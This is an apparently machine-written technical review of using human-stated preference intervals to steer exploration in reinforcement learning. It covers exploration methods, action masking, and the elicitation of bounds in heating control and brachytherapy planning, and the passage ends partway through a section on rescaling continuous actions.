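# Using human preference intervals to guide exploration in reinforcement learning

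## What a preference interval is and how agents explore without one

In reinforcement learning, a preference interval is a lower and an upper limit that a person places on a learning program's actions, on the results of those actions, or on the importance of each of its goals. The program uses these limits to narrow or steer what it tries while it learns. For example, a householder might let a heating controller use thermostat settings between 19 and 21 °C. Researchers have not settled on one term and also write of bounds, bands, thresholds and constraints. Studies differ in what the range covers and in whether a real person supplied it.

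An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions before it has any evidence about them. The usual ways of choosing which actions to try don't use information about what a person would accept. A preference interval is one way to give the agent that information early.

### Reward, policy and exploration

Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard model as a loop. At each step the learning program, or agent, receives some indication of the state of its environment and chooses an action. The action changes the state, and the agent receives a number, the reward, that rates the change. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. The agent's task is to find a policy that maximises the long-run sum of rewards. Most work discounts later rewards, so the agent maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between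 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now.

After each action, the agent sees the reward for that action but not which action would have been best, so it has to try others to find out. Exploration means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best based on what the agent knows so far. An agent that only exploits can settle permanently on a mediocre action. If the best action gives poor results the first few times, the agent stops choosing it and never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

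### Exploring at random

The simplest remedy is a rule called epsilon-greedy. The agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimated value (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*). Designers often start with a large ε and lower it as the estimates improve. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) observed that most practical methods of the time relied on simple rules like this one, and *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) still lists epsilon-greedy as a common approach.

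Its weakness, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, is that when the agent experiments, it is as likely to pick a plainly hopeless action as a promising one. A refinement called Boltzmann exploration favors actions that look better by giving each one a probability proportional to e^(v/T), where v is the action's estimated value and T is a "temperature" that sets how much chance enters. But the agent has only its own estimates to use, and at the start they hold almost no information, so the choice is nearly uniform.

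An agent that acts at random also rarely completes a long, exact sequence of actions. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a standard test of exploration, a random player finds the key in the first room once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves that room once every few million.

### Exploring for novelty

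The other standard method rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. It replaces the environment's reward e with e + i, where i is a novelty bonus that shrinks with experience. If n is the number of visits to a state, common choices are i = 1/n and i = 1/√n. With the second formula, the bonus is 1 on the first visit, 1/2 on the fourth and 1/10 on the hundredth.

Plain counts fail in large environments, where almost no state ever occurs twice. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with a "pseudo-count". A statistical model assigns each game screen a probability ρ, which rises to ρ′ after the model sees that screen once more. The pseudo-count is ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ). For instance, a rise from 0.10 to 0.11 corresponds to about nine earlier visits. With a bonus based on the pseudo-count, their agent learned to reach 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game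 in which most published agents had scored close to zero. Burda and colleagues instead measured novelty by one neural network's error in predicting the output of a second, randomly generated network. Their best agent often found 22 rooms.

These are large gains in coverage, but in Burda and colleagues' experiments the bonus spiked when the agent lost a life as well as when it picked up an object. Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull and walked between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such states earn a large bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

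Novelty can also mislead an agent in safer surroundings. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) analysed a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup the agent can either inspect the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or switch on a display of random digits and colours that carries no information about the alarm. They proved that, for the count-based bonus they specified and any scoring period of 64 steps or more, every bonus-maximising policy skips the inspection. The proof does not establish how any particular trained agent behaves.

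Under both methods the agent learns what a person wants only through the reward, which arrives after the action. Even a reward that captured those wishes perfectly would not prevent the first bad choices, because the agent learns that they are bad by making them. These choices waste computing time in a video game, but in an occupied building they make people uncomfortable. To avoid a random start for this reason, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, first trained a reinforcement learning agent to copy the existing controller. They then let it run the heating of a house in Indiana for a month. The occupants still filed their first discomfort report on the second day, when indoor temperatures dropped.

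### What a preference interval can limit

A range on actions limits what the agent may choose, such as a thermostat setting, a speed or a dose. The designer can enforce it with an action mask, which removes every action outside the range before the agent picks one.

A range on outcomes limits the results of an agent's actions. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of people living around a lake who want its level kept within a certain range to avoid floods and protect recreation. Outcomes depend on more than the agent, so no filter can guarantee them. *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) tested heat-pump controllers in a simulated house with a comfort band centred on 22.5 °C. Every controller left the band at times, even those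 designed to treat it as a strict limit, partly because a run could begin outside the band and the house had no cooling. No occupant chose the band; the simulation drew its width at random, between half a degree and three degrees either side of the centre while the house was occupied.

The third kind of range applies to trade-off weights. When an agent has several goals, an objective vector lists a policy's score on each. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, so none of them can improve on one goal without losing on another. In a small real case, Mulayim and colleagues compared their learning agent with a constant thermostat setting and with a predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the house.

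| Controller | Heating energy saved | Predicted share of people dissatisfied with the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Constant setting | 0% (baseline) | 7.3% |
| Predictive controller | 18.1% | 9.9% |
| Learning agent | 20.9% | 13.5% |

Taken at face value, these figures put all three on the front, although the difference in energy between the last two is well within statistical error. To choose among them, somebody has to decide how much comfort matters. The usual method is to give each goal a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and multiply each score by its weight before adding the scores together. If the units are a point of dissatisfaction and a point of energy saved, the learning agent is best when the weight on comfort is below about 0.44, the predictive controller is best between about 0.44 and 0.87, and the constant setting is best above that. For a user who cannot name an exact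 weight but is sure that it lies between 0.5 and 0.8, the predictive controller is therefore the best choice.

Hayes and colleagues argue that anything the designer knows about the user's priorities can shrink the set of policies worth learning and so make learning more efficient. How strictly the agent should keep to a range is a separate decision. The person may intend the range as a hard limit that the agent must not cross, or as a soft target that it may miss for a penalty.

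### Confidence intervals, comparisons and safety constraints

Intervals already have a different, well-known use in reinforcement learning. In Kaelbling's interval estimation algorithm, which Kaelbling and colleagues describe in their survey, the agent records how often it has tried each action and how often the action succeeded. It computes a confidence interval for each action's success rate and takes the action whose interval has the highest upper end. If one action has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and another in 10 of 20, the upper ends of their 95% intervals are about 0.70 and 0.72. The agent therefore tries the second action, whose success rate is lower so far but less certain.

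A confidence interval of this kind describes the agent's uncertainty and narrows as the agent collects data. A preference interval describes what a person will accept, and more trials don't narrow it by themselves. The two can also conflict, as when the agent has reason to try 25 °C because the confidence interval for that untried setting is very wide, but the setting is outside the householder's range.

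"Preference" already has an established meaning in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues review five forms of human guidance, and they use the term for a trainer watching two behaviours and picking the better one. None of the five forms is a stated range. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known system based on comparisons. People chose between pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a neural network learned a reward function that accounted for their choices. In its basic form, the model converts the difference between two clips' total rewards into a probability, so a clip scoring one point higher has about a 73% chance of being chosen. An average comparison took three to five seconds, and the experiments with human feedback took between half an hour and five hours of people's time.

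Comparisons rank options but don't show which ones are acceptable. If a householder prefers 20 °C to 24 °C, and 24 °C to 25 °C, those preferences don't show whether 24 °C is tolerable. Comparisons also require behaviour to compare, which the agent had to produce in that system, whereas a person can state a range before the agent has done anything.

Safety constraints are mathematically the closest to preference intervals. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) describes the usual problem as finding the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a threshold d. A designer could write a comfortable temperature range the same way, counting each degree outside the range as a cost. But the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls safety, in the applications it covers, "a design requirement rather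 than an optional penalty". Such a limit is required for its own sake, so finding a higher reward beyond it doesn't justify crossing it. A preference interval is meant to help the agent find behaviour the person likes, so the person may well want to change the interval if the agent finds something better outside it.

The Indiana house had both preferred temperatures and a fixed minimum. The occupants preferred 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day. On a very cold day, the learning agent generally kept the house one or two degrees cooler than they preferred to save energy. Mulayim and colleagues blocked every setting below 17 °C, whatever the agent had learned.

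### A heating agent's first day

A simpler heating agent chooses one of ten thermostat settings at the start of each hour, the whole degrees from 16 to 25 °C. At the end of the hour it receives a reward that reflects the user's comfort and the energy used. On the first morning it has no data. The user, asked in advance, wants settings from 19 to 21 °C. This is a range of actions, not of room temperatures, since the room may be warmer or cooler than the setting, particularly in the first hour after a change.

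The unrestricted baseline is the same learning algorithm run without the user's range. Under epsilon-greedy with ε close to 1, all ten settings are about equally likely each hour, including the seven the user did not want. The house might be set to 24 °C at one in the morning, 16 °C at breakfast and 22 °C at noon. With a strong novelty bonus, the agent tries all ten settings before repeating any, because each untried setting carries the largest bonus. The user therefore experiences both 16 and 25 °C before mid-morning.

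With the range in place, a mask removes 16 to 18 and 22 to 25 °C before each choice. The agent still has no information about which setting is best and still picks at random, but only among 19, 20 and 21 °C. The user may notice the changes but have little to complain about. By midnight the agent has probably tried all three settings several times and can begin to compare them, but it has learned nothing about the other seven.

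### Two ways a range can trap an agent

That remaining ignorance is harmless if the best setting is 20 °C, but if it is 18 °C, the agent will never find out. This failure, in which the best policy lies outside the range, is the excluded optimum. Similarly, a commuter who only considers leaving home between 8:00 and 8:30 may learn the best time within that half-hour, but cannot learn from those trips that the roads are empty at 7:40. A purely greedy agent gets trapped in the same way when the best action is "starved of data", as Kaelbling and colleagues put it, but here the cause is a person's instruction.

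People misjudge their own ranges, or at least describe them too simply. Mulayim and colleagues received three discomfort reports. Two of them came when the thermostat setting and the indoor temperature were both 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had said they wanted at that time.

In a blocked path, by contrast, the good policy lies inside the range, but the agent can learn it only by passing through behaviour outside the range. Someone who types 40 words a minute with two fingers could eventually reach 70 by touch-typing, but they will not learn to do it if they insist on never dropping below 35, because they would be slower than that in the first weeks of practice. Similarly, the heating agent might need to learn how late it can switch the heating on and still have the room at 19 °C by breakfast. To find out, it has to let the house cool well below 19 °C on a few nights and measure how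 quickly it warms up again.

A version of this problem arose in the Indiana study. Mulayim and colleagues note that learning an accurate model of a building often requires pushing it beyond its usual operating range, and the data for their predictive controller included nights with the heating turned down. For the learning agent, they prioritized copying the existing controller, left out such disturbances and knowingly accepted an imperfect model. The agent still saved about a fifth of the heating energy, so being unable to explore some conditions does not always hurt performance much.

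The two failures need different fixes. If the range excludes the optimum, the agent can't reach it until someone moves the range. When the range only blocks the path, it is enough to let the agent leave temporarily and restore the original limits once it has learned what it needed. It is harder to tell which failure has occurred, because rewards can rise and then level off in both cases, and there are no trials outside the limits to show what the agent missed.

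## Getting the range from a person

To get a preference interval from a person, an agent's designer must decide which quantity to ask about, whether the person's numbers are targets or limits, and how often to ask. Most research on these choices comes from multi-objective optimisation, in which software searches for one design or plan that does well on several competing goals. People in that field have the same difficulty expressing what they want as numbers, although no agent learns from rewards there.

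### Which quantity to ask about

A range on actions is the easiest to enforce, but people can state one only if they know what the actions lead to. A householder usually does, because a thermostat setting of 20 °C tends to produce a room at about 20 °C. In high-dose-rate brachytherapy, a treatment for cervical cancer, a radioactive source stops for some seconds at each of several positions in or beside the tumour. The actions are the stopping times, but clinicians don't think in those terms. *ALMo* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2026) describes planning software that instead takes ranges on the share of the tumour that receives the full dose and on the dose to each nearby organ, then works out the stopping times.

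Trade-off weights are even harder to state. Ceyhan (2026) points out in *ParetoChat* that the effect of a weight depends on each goal's units and scale, and that results can change unevenly as the weight changes. For example, Ceyhan ran the courier-assignment software of the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway on a past snapshot of 349 orders, varying the weights on couriers' travel time to pickups, delivery delay and pickup delay. With the weights rescaled to add up to 1, raising the weight on travel from 0.47 to 0.67 saved 15 minutes of travel in total and added 27 minutes of delivery delay. Raising it from 0.76 to 0.83 saved 21 minutes of travel and added 138 minutes of delivery delay.

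A manager who gave a range of 0.75 to 0.85 for that weight would probably not realise how much delay it allowed. A limit such as "no more than 210 minutes of delay in total" is much easier to understand. But the company's software could not have used that answer, because it accepts only weights or an order of priority. The questions a designer can ask therefore depend partly on which answers the learning algorithm can use.

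### Soft targets, hard limits or both

Optimisation researchers have long distinguished the level a person needs from the level they hope for. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search for the Bi-objective Inventory Routing Problem* (2014) uses the field's usual names, "reservation level" for the minimum requirement and "aspiration level" for the desired one. More recent work calls them hard and soft bounds, which correspond to a hard limit and a soft target.

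*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives a brachytherapy example with soft and hard bounds for two competing goals.

| Goal | Desired (soft target) | Required (hard limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour coverage | above 95% | above 90% |
| Radiation dose to the bladder | below 513 cGy | below 601 cGy |

The centigray is a unit of absorbed radiation. More coverage generally means more radiation to the bladder, so a plan that meets both targets may not exist. If a clinician gave only targets, the software could not distinguish a tolerable miss from a dangerous one. With only limits, it would treat 90.1% and 95% coverage as equally acceptable.

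*Modeling Multi-Objective Tradeoffs with Monotonic Utility Functions* (Chen, Dullerud and colleagues, 2024) turns the two levels into a score. If H is the hard limit, S the soft target and x the result, let r = (x − H)/(S − H). The score is minus infinity when r is below 0, so no gain elsewhere can make up for crossing the limit. Between the limit and the target, the score equals r. Above the target, it is 1 + β(r − 1), where β is between 0 and 1, until it reaches a ceiling. With a limit of 90% coverage, a target of 95% and β at 0.25, coverage of 92% scores 0.4 and 97% scores 1.1. Two extra points of coverage are therefore worth four times as much just above the limit as just above the target. The formula also works when lower is better. A bladder dose of 557 cGy, halfway between the limit and the target, scores 0.5.

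The two levels give a range of 90 to 95%, but a plan with 97% coverage is still better than one with 95%. A room, however, can be too hot as well as too cold, so a householder would need to set a target and a limit at each end of a heating range, perhaps 19 to 21 °C desired and 17 to 23 °C required.

People sometimes relax their own hard limits. Chen, Truong and colleagues describe a clinician who finds that every plan with more than 95% coverage brings the bladder close to 601 cGy. The clinician may then lower the desired coverage, or even the required coverage, to get a safer balance.

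### Asking once or repeatedly

Asking the user for the range once takes the least effort, and it suits experts who already know their field's usual numbers. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 method, the user states the bounds in advance, and the software returns a few varied options within them. In several of their test problems, a set of five options kept more than 99% of the value of the much larger set it came from.

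Asking repeatedly lets people correct themselves. *Interactive Reference Point-Based Guided Local Search* notes that people who see results along the way learn what is feasible and form realistic expectations. Evidence on whether stated targets improve a search is mixed. Li, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Does Preference Always Help?*, found no consensus on whether using a person's preferences during the search works better than choosing after the search ends. They concluded that asking interactively can fix part of the problem.

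More rounds help if the person completes them. Ceyhan tested a conversational system with a simulated user, a language model that rated solutions by a scoring formula hidden from the system. On a problem with three goals, the simulated user found the best solution in 1 of 30 runs when it could stop at any time, and in 9 of 30 when instructed to continue for at least 15 rounds. On a problem with four goals, the count rose only from 5 to 7. Ceyhan cautions that real people may complete only a few rounds and may settle for a good enough solution.

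In each round, the person picks a favourite policy in some methods and moves a bound in others.

### How Active-MoSH works

Active-MoSH, which Chen and colleagues developed at Stanford, is the most fully described method for moving bounds. It is a method for expensive optimisation, not reinforcement learning. There is no policy and no reward, and the software looks for a single plan that takes time to compute and to check. Each round goes as follows:

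1. The software displays a few options, all of them on or near the Pareto front. In the opening round, it bases them on a target and a limit that the person has entered for each goal.
2. The person moves one bound on one goal, up or down. Chen and colleagues allow only one move per round because changing several goals at once might overwhelm people.
3. The software updates its estimates of the person's true bounds and trade-off weights, and uses them to choose the next options.

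To choose which options to show, the software repeatedly draws a plausible set of bounds and weights from its current estimates and finds the best option for each draw. It then narrows these options to a small set that should contain something close to the best one, whatever the person's real weights are. At the end, the person can pick any option from any round.

Chen and colleagues assume that the person has a true bound in mind but states it imprecisely. The software therefore keeps a probability distribution for each bound and updates it by Bayes' rule. For example, suppose its estimate of the required coverage starts at 90% with a standard deviation of 2 points, and people's statements are typically off by 2 points as well. If the clinician then says 88%, the old estimate and the new statement carry equal weight, so the estimate moves to 89% and its standard deviation falls to about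 1.4 points. If the clinician says 88% again, the estimate moves to about 88.7%.

This protects the search from entry mistakes, but it has two drawbacks. First, the order of the statements does not affect the result, so an uninformed early answer counts as much as one the person gives after seeing many plans. This works poorly when the person's limit has really changed. Second, the software uses an estimate of the limit, so it may consider plans slightly beyond the number the person entered. Where crossing a limit would cause harm, the designer needs a separate fixed check.

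**Each move is also a ranking.** Moving a bound does not directly reveal how much one goal matters compared with another. Chen and colleagues infer this by treating the move as if the person had ranked the options on display, with those closest to the moved bound first. Suppose the clinician sees these three plans and lowers the required coverage from 90% to 88%:

| Plan | Tumour coverage | Bladder dose |
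|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 590 cGy |
| B | 93% | 555 cGy |
| C | 91% | 530 cGy |

The software records the ranking C, B, A and calculates how likely it would be under different trade-off weights, using a standard formula called the Plackett–Luce model. The probability that an option comes first is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each option's score. The model calculates the probability for second place in the same way, using only the remaining options. If one set of weights, favouring the bladder, gives C, B and A scores of 2, 1 and 0, the ranking has a probability of about 49%. If another set, favouring the tumour, gives them scores of 0, 1 and 2, the probability is about 2%. This one ranking therefore makes the first set of weights about 20 times more plausible relative to the second.

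Reading the lowered limit as a sign that the clinician cares more about the bladder is only a guess, because the clinician might have lowered it out of curiosity. Chen and colleagues' simulations gave worse results without this step. But their simulated user moved bounds by fixed rules towards a known ideal, so it never moved a bound out of curiosity.

If the person leaves every bound unchanged, the software treats that as confirmation and assigns more confidence to its current estimates. The full version of the method, Active-C-MoSH, also searches slightly beyond the stated bounds for better options.

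Most of this procedure could carry over to reinforcement learning. The options would be trained policies, and the bounds would apply to each policy's scores in its objective vector. But producing a single option might take a whole training run, so each round would need much more time and computation. The bounds would protect people during training only if the agent had to stay within them while it explored.

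### Tests on cancer treatment plans

ALMo, from the same group, lets clinicians move sliders for the desired and required levels. In tests on 20 past cases, a clinician chose the best of three plans the software produced for each patient and graded it against the plan the patient had received. The clinician graded 13 as improvements and gave the other seven a grade that covered both minor deficiencies and plans no better than the original. The researchers then adjusted the sliders themselves on five more cases and took 17.6 minutes on average, compared with the 30 to 90 minutes other studies report for conventional planning. Chen and colleagues have yet to test ALMo during a live procedure, when the patient is under anaesthetic and time matters most.

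The Active-MoSH case study compared moving bounds with other ways of giving feedback. A domain expert had 30 minutes to find plans comparable to the approved ones for three past patients, balancing six goals. Chen and colleagues divided each plan's value on every goal by the approved plan's value and averaged the results, so a score of 1 means as good as the approved plan. Active-MoSH scored 1.11, ranking all the options scored 0.82, and ranking only some options and choosing between pairs each scored 0.80.

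For one patient, the approved plan had 95.6% coverage and a bladder dose of 457.8 cGy. Using Active-MoSH, the expert found a plan that improved both, to 96.0% and 436.2 cGy. With pairwise choices, the expert struggled to improve on a plan with 89.0% coverage, which is below the level required in the earlier example, and a bladder dose of 556.3 cGy.

These differences are large, but they come from three patients and apparently one expert. Someone choosing between pairs also cannot enter a number such as 601 cGy, so part of the advantage may come from the information in the opening bounds, with the later adjustments adding less. The study does not measure the two effects separately.

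### A test with magazine covers

Chen and colleagues also ran a study with 21 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker played the designer of an educational magazine and chose an AI-generated cover picture of Albert Einstein or Barack Obama. Each picture came with scores for realism and vivid colour, two goals that tended to conflict. A written brief described the balance the magazine wanted. Workers first had to pass a short quiz on the methods. They then tried four kinds of feedback in random order, each with a different brief, and used each one until they found a picture they thought suitable.

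By the second round, workers who moved bounds had seen better options than those who chose between pairs or ranked all the pictures (adjusted p = 0.05 for both). The difference between moving bounds and ranking only the top three was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Afterwards, the workers rated each method from 1 to 5.

| Feedback | Average time per answer | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust |
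|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a bound (Active-C-MoSH) | 9.7 s | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |
| Choosing between two pictures | 2.8 s | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Ranking the top three | 16.7 s | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Ranking all the pictures | 11.5 s | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |

Workers found bounds the most expressive method and the most tiring. The early lead for bounds calls for caution, because workers could adjust several bounds in the first round, starting from a region the researchers had guessed from the brief. The other methods had no such head start. Workers also took their preferences from the brief, so the study measured how well people can communicate a preference they have just read, not whether they know their own.

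A worker could make three or four pairwise choices in the time it took to move one bound. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated two of their simulations, accounting for the time each method takes. On brachytherapy, Active-MoSH still reached 97% of the best achievable score, compared with 77% for pairwise choices. On the design of a small structural frame, both methods reached 97%. Whether bounds are worth the extra effort depends on the problem.

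### Why stated ranges are unreliable

**People usually give a range without having seen what is achievable.** Chen and colleagues show one set of ten plans on ALMo's screen, all of which kept the bladder below its desired 513 cGy. The bowel was harder to protect. Its desired dose was 411 cGy and its limit was 464 cGy. All four plans with the highest tumour coverage exceeded the desired dose, and one of them exceeded the limit. For that patient, a clinician thinking about ranges in advance would have needed to focus on the bowel rather than the bladder.

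**People anchor on what they are shown.** They tend to stay close to the first number they see, even if it is irrelevant. *The Interval Anchoring Effect* reports four experiments comparing single numbers with ranges, such as a computer price "within $800–1,200". Both produced strong anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory* asked 320 people to name the level of a goal that was halfway in value between two other levels, and found that the starting point used by the analyst asking the questions could shift their answers.

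Anchoring is very robust for factual questions, but attempts to reproduce it for the prices people would pay have had inconsistent results. Choosing a comfortable temperature is probably more like naming a price than answering a factual question, so the size of the effect on preference intervals is uncertain. Still, if a heating app's slider starts at 19 to 21 °C, users who would otherwise have said 17 to 20 °C may leave it there. The magazine study had the same weakness, since workers started from the researchers' guess. In medicine, the starting numbers often come from professional guidelines, as ALMo's do. Staying close to those numbers is easier to defend, though they may still be wrong for a particular patient.

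**People get tired.** *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* gives some indirect evidence of this. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually means training on people's comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues taught people the points available in a simple delivery game and asked them to compare routes. Some learned to judge a route by the points it collected, and others learned a harder rule, based on how far its moves fell short of the best possible ones. Training shifted people's answers towards the rule they had learned while they stayed in the same game. When they had to learn a second game before answering, training in the harder rule no longer had a measurable effect, and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, although people's answers were already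 fairly close to that rule without training, which left less room for change.

Fatigue is a particular problem for Active-MoSH because the software treats an unchanged bound as agreement. If a clinician is too tired to move another slider, the software assigns more confidence to a range that may be wrong. The magazine study has a similar ambiguity. Chen and colleagues interpreted stopping soon after a good picture appeared as a sign of confidence, but they acknowledge that tiredness or lack of time could also make workers stop then.

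**Beliefs about the agent change what people prefer.** Someone choosing how a car should drive may favour a quick route along a cliff if the driver is an expert, and a slower inland route if the driver is a beginner. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people judge a learning agent this way. They recruited 259 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster, with less room for error, and the other drove more cautiously.

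After attention checks, 146 people remained, and the researchers randomly removed eight more to leave 46 in each group. They analysed only the answers participants gave with extremely high confidence, and averaged them for each person. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033). People who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the competent car (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means that two groups answer alike. The group with no video did not differ significantly from either other group.

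The result is modest, and it comes from two very different videos and from the participants who passed the checks, a little over half of the total. Dandekar and colleagues studied comparisons and did not ask anyone for a range, but the same reasoning would apply to ranges. A person who thinks a car is clumsy has good reason to set a low speed limit and a wide gap to the car in front. If the car later becomes skilled and nobody revisits those numbers, they may exclude the best way for it to drive.

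Dandekar and colleagues estimated the effect of wrong beliefs with a simulated user in a small grid world, where a goal and a cliff were a few squares apart. The simulated user compared routes based on a belief about how often the agent moved at random. When the agent never moved at random, an accurate belief led to an average return of 7.92, and believing that half its moves were random led to 3.47. When half its moves were random, an accurate belief led to −7.36, and believing that none were led to −8.45 because the agent learned to walk near the cliff and often fell off. But when 10% of its moves were random, believing that none were led to a higher return than the accurate belief, 3.11 against 1.47.

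Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour between rounds of questions, to make their beliefs more accurate. For a preference interval, that would mean asking again as the agent improves. But seeing the agent's current behaviour may anchor people to it, so that they name a range around it even when they would prefer something quite different. A designer could reduce that risk by asking for the range first, then showing the behaviour and asking whether the person wants to change the range.

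## Limiting the actions an agent may try

The most direct way to enforce a person's range of acceptable actions is an action mask, which removes the actions outside it. The agent then has fewer actions to compare, so it usually learns faster, but it can do no better than the best policy inside the range. Whether the range helps overall depends on how good the removed actions were, how many there were and how long the agent will run.

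### Masking a list of actions

Many agents keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total discounted reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the agent takes an action, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over the actions a′ it could take next. As Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain, a mask changes this procedure at three points:

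1. When the agent explores, it draws at random from the allowed actions only.
2. When it exploits, it takes the allowed action with the highest estimate.
3. When it updates an estimate, the maximum in the target runs over the allowed actions only.

The estimates will be wrong if the maximum in the update includes forbidden actions. Suppose the heating agent earns a reward of 0.6 for an hour at 20 °C, with γ at 0.9. Its highest estimate for an allowed setting in the next hour is 3.0, but 22 °C, which is forbidden, still has its starting value of 5.0. The correct target is 0.6 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.3. If the maximum included 22 °C, the target would be 0.6 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.1, and the agent would credit 20 °C with rewards that depend on a forbidden choice. Since the agent never tries 22 °C, no experience would correct the 5.0.

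Other agents learn a policy directly. A neural network gives each action a score, and the Plackett–Luce formula for first place converts the scores into probabilities. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, give an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has a probability of 25%. To mask the third action, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the other three probabilities rise to 33%. If the agent then takes the first action and earns a reward of 1, the learning step changes the four scores in the proportions 0.67, −0.33, 0 and −0.33. Without the mask, the proportions would be 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The zero means that the agent learns nothing about the masked action. Huang and Ontañón proved that these steps are still a correct gradient for the masked policy.

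A designer could instead leave every action available and subtract a penalty when the agent goes outside the range. *VAM* (2026), which uses masks to steer the exploration of language models learning chess, notes that an unlimited penalty amounts to a hard mask, because the best policy then gives outside actions zero probability. But an agent learns about a penalty only by incurring it. Huang and Ontañón compared masks with penalties in a simple strategy game, where the agent earned points by sending a worker to gather resources. The agent had to select a map square containing one of its own units. A random pick was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4 by 4 map and about 0.35% of the time on a 24 by 24 map. Masked agents averaged the full score of 40 on all four map sizes. With penalties, the best agents also scored 40 on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on the three larger ones.

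*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this difference. In its example, an agent must walk along a corridor and then descend a staircase. "Descend" is useless in the corridor, so training lowers its score there. The same network parameters produce the scores at the staircase, so "descend" becomes less likely there too, before the agent has ever reached it. Under the paper's conditions, the probability of "descend" at the staircase is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with each training step. With ten actions and K at 3, the probability is at most 0.5%, down from 10% at the start.

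A heating range that changes with the time of day could cause the same problem. Suppose the user wants 19 to 21 °C by day and 16 to 18 °C at night. An agent that is penalized for leaving the range and trains mostly on daytime hours may rarely try 17 °C at night. A mask blocks 17 °C during the day without changing its score.

These experiments masked actions that could not achieve anything, such as giving orders to an empty square. Some valid action is always better, so the mask never excludes the best policy. But a preference interval removes actions that work, and these may include the best ones. The results on speed are therefore relevant to preference intervals, but they don't show that limiting an agent to a person's range will be harmless in the long run.

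Agents trained with an action mask can perform worse when it is removed. Huang and Ontañón tested their trained agents without the mask, and the average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. A heating agent whose user widens the allowed range after a month has a similar problem. It has no experience of the new settings, so it must start exploring again before it can use them well.

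### Masking a continuous range

Many thermostats, motors and pumps accept any value between two limits, so a filter cannot work by removing actions from a list. Suppose a thermostat accepts settings from 16 to 25 °C, the user's preferred range is 19 to 21 °C, and the agent proposes 24 °C. A designer can handle this proposal in three common ways.

| Method | What 24 °C becomes | Effect on exploration |
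|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 21 °C, the nearest allowed value | Too many trials at exactly 19 and 21 °C |
| Rescaling | 20.8 °C | The same pattern of trials, squeezed into the range |
| Resampling | A random value from 19 to 21 °C | More random trials across the whole range |

Clipping distorts early exploration the most. If the agent's first proposals are spread evenly from 16 to 25 °C, a third of them fall below 19 °C and four-ninths above 21 °C. Clipping moves these proposals to the nearest end point, so 78% of the trials test 19 or 21 °C and the agent learns little about the settings between them.

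Rescaling avoids this by converting every proposal, including those already inside the allowed range. If the full range runs from m to M and the allowed range from l to u, a proposal a becomes l + (a − m)(u − l)/(M − m). A proposal of 16 °C becomes 19 °C, 22 °C becomes 20.3 °C and 25 °C becomes 21 °C.

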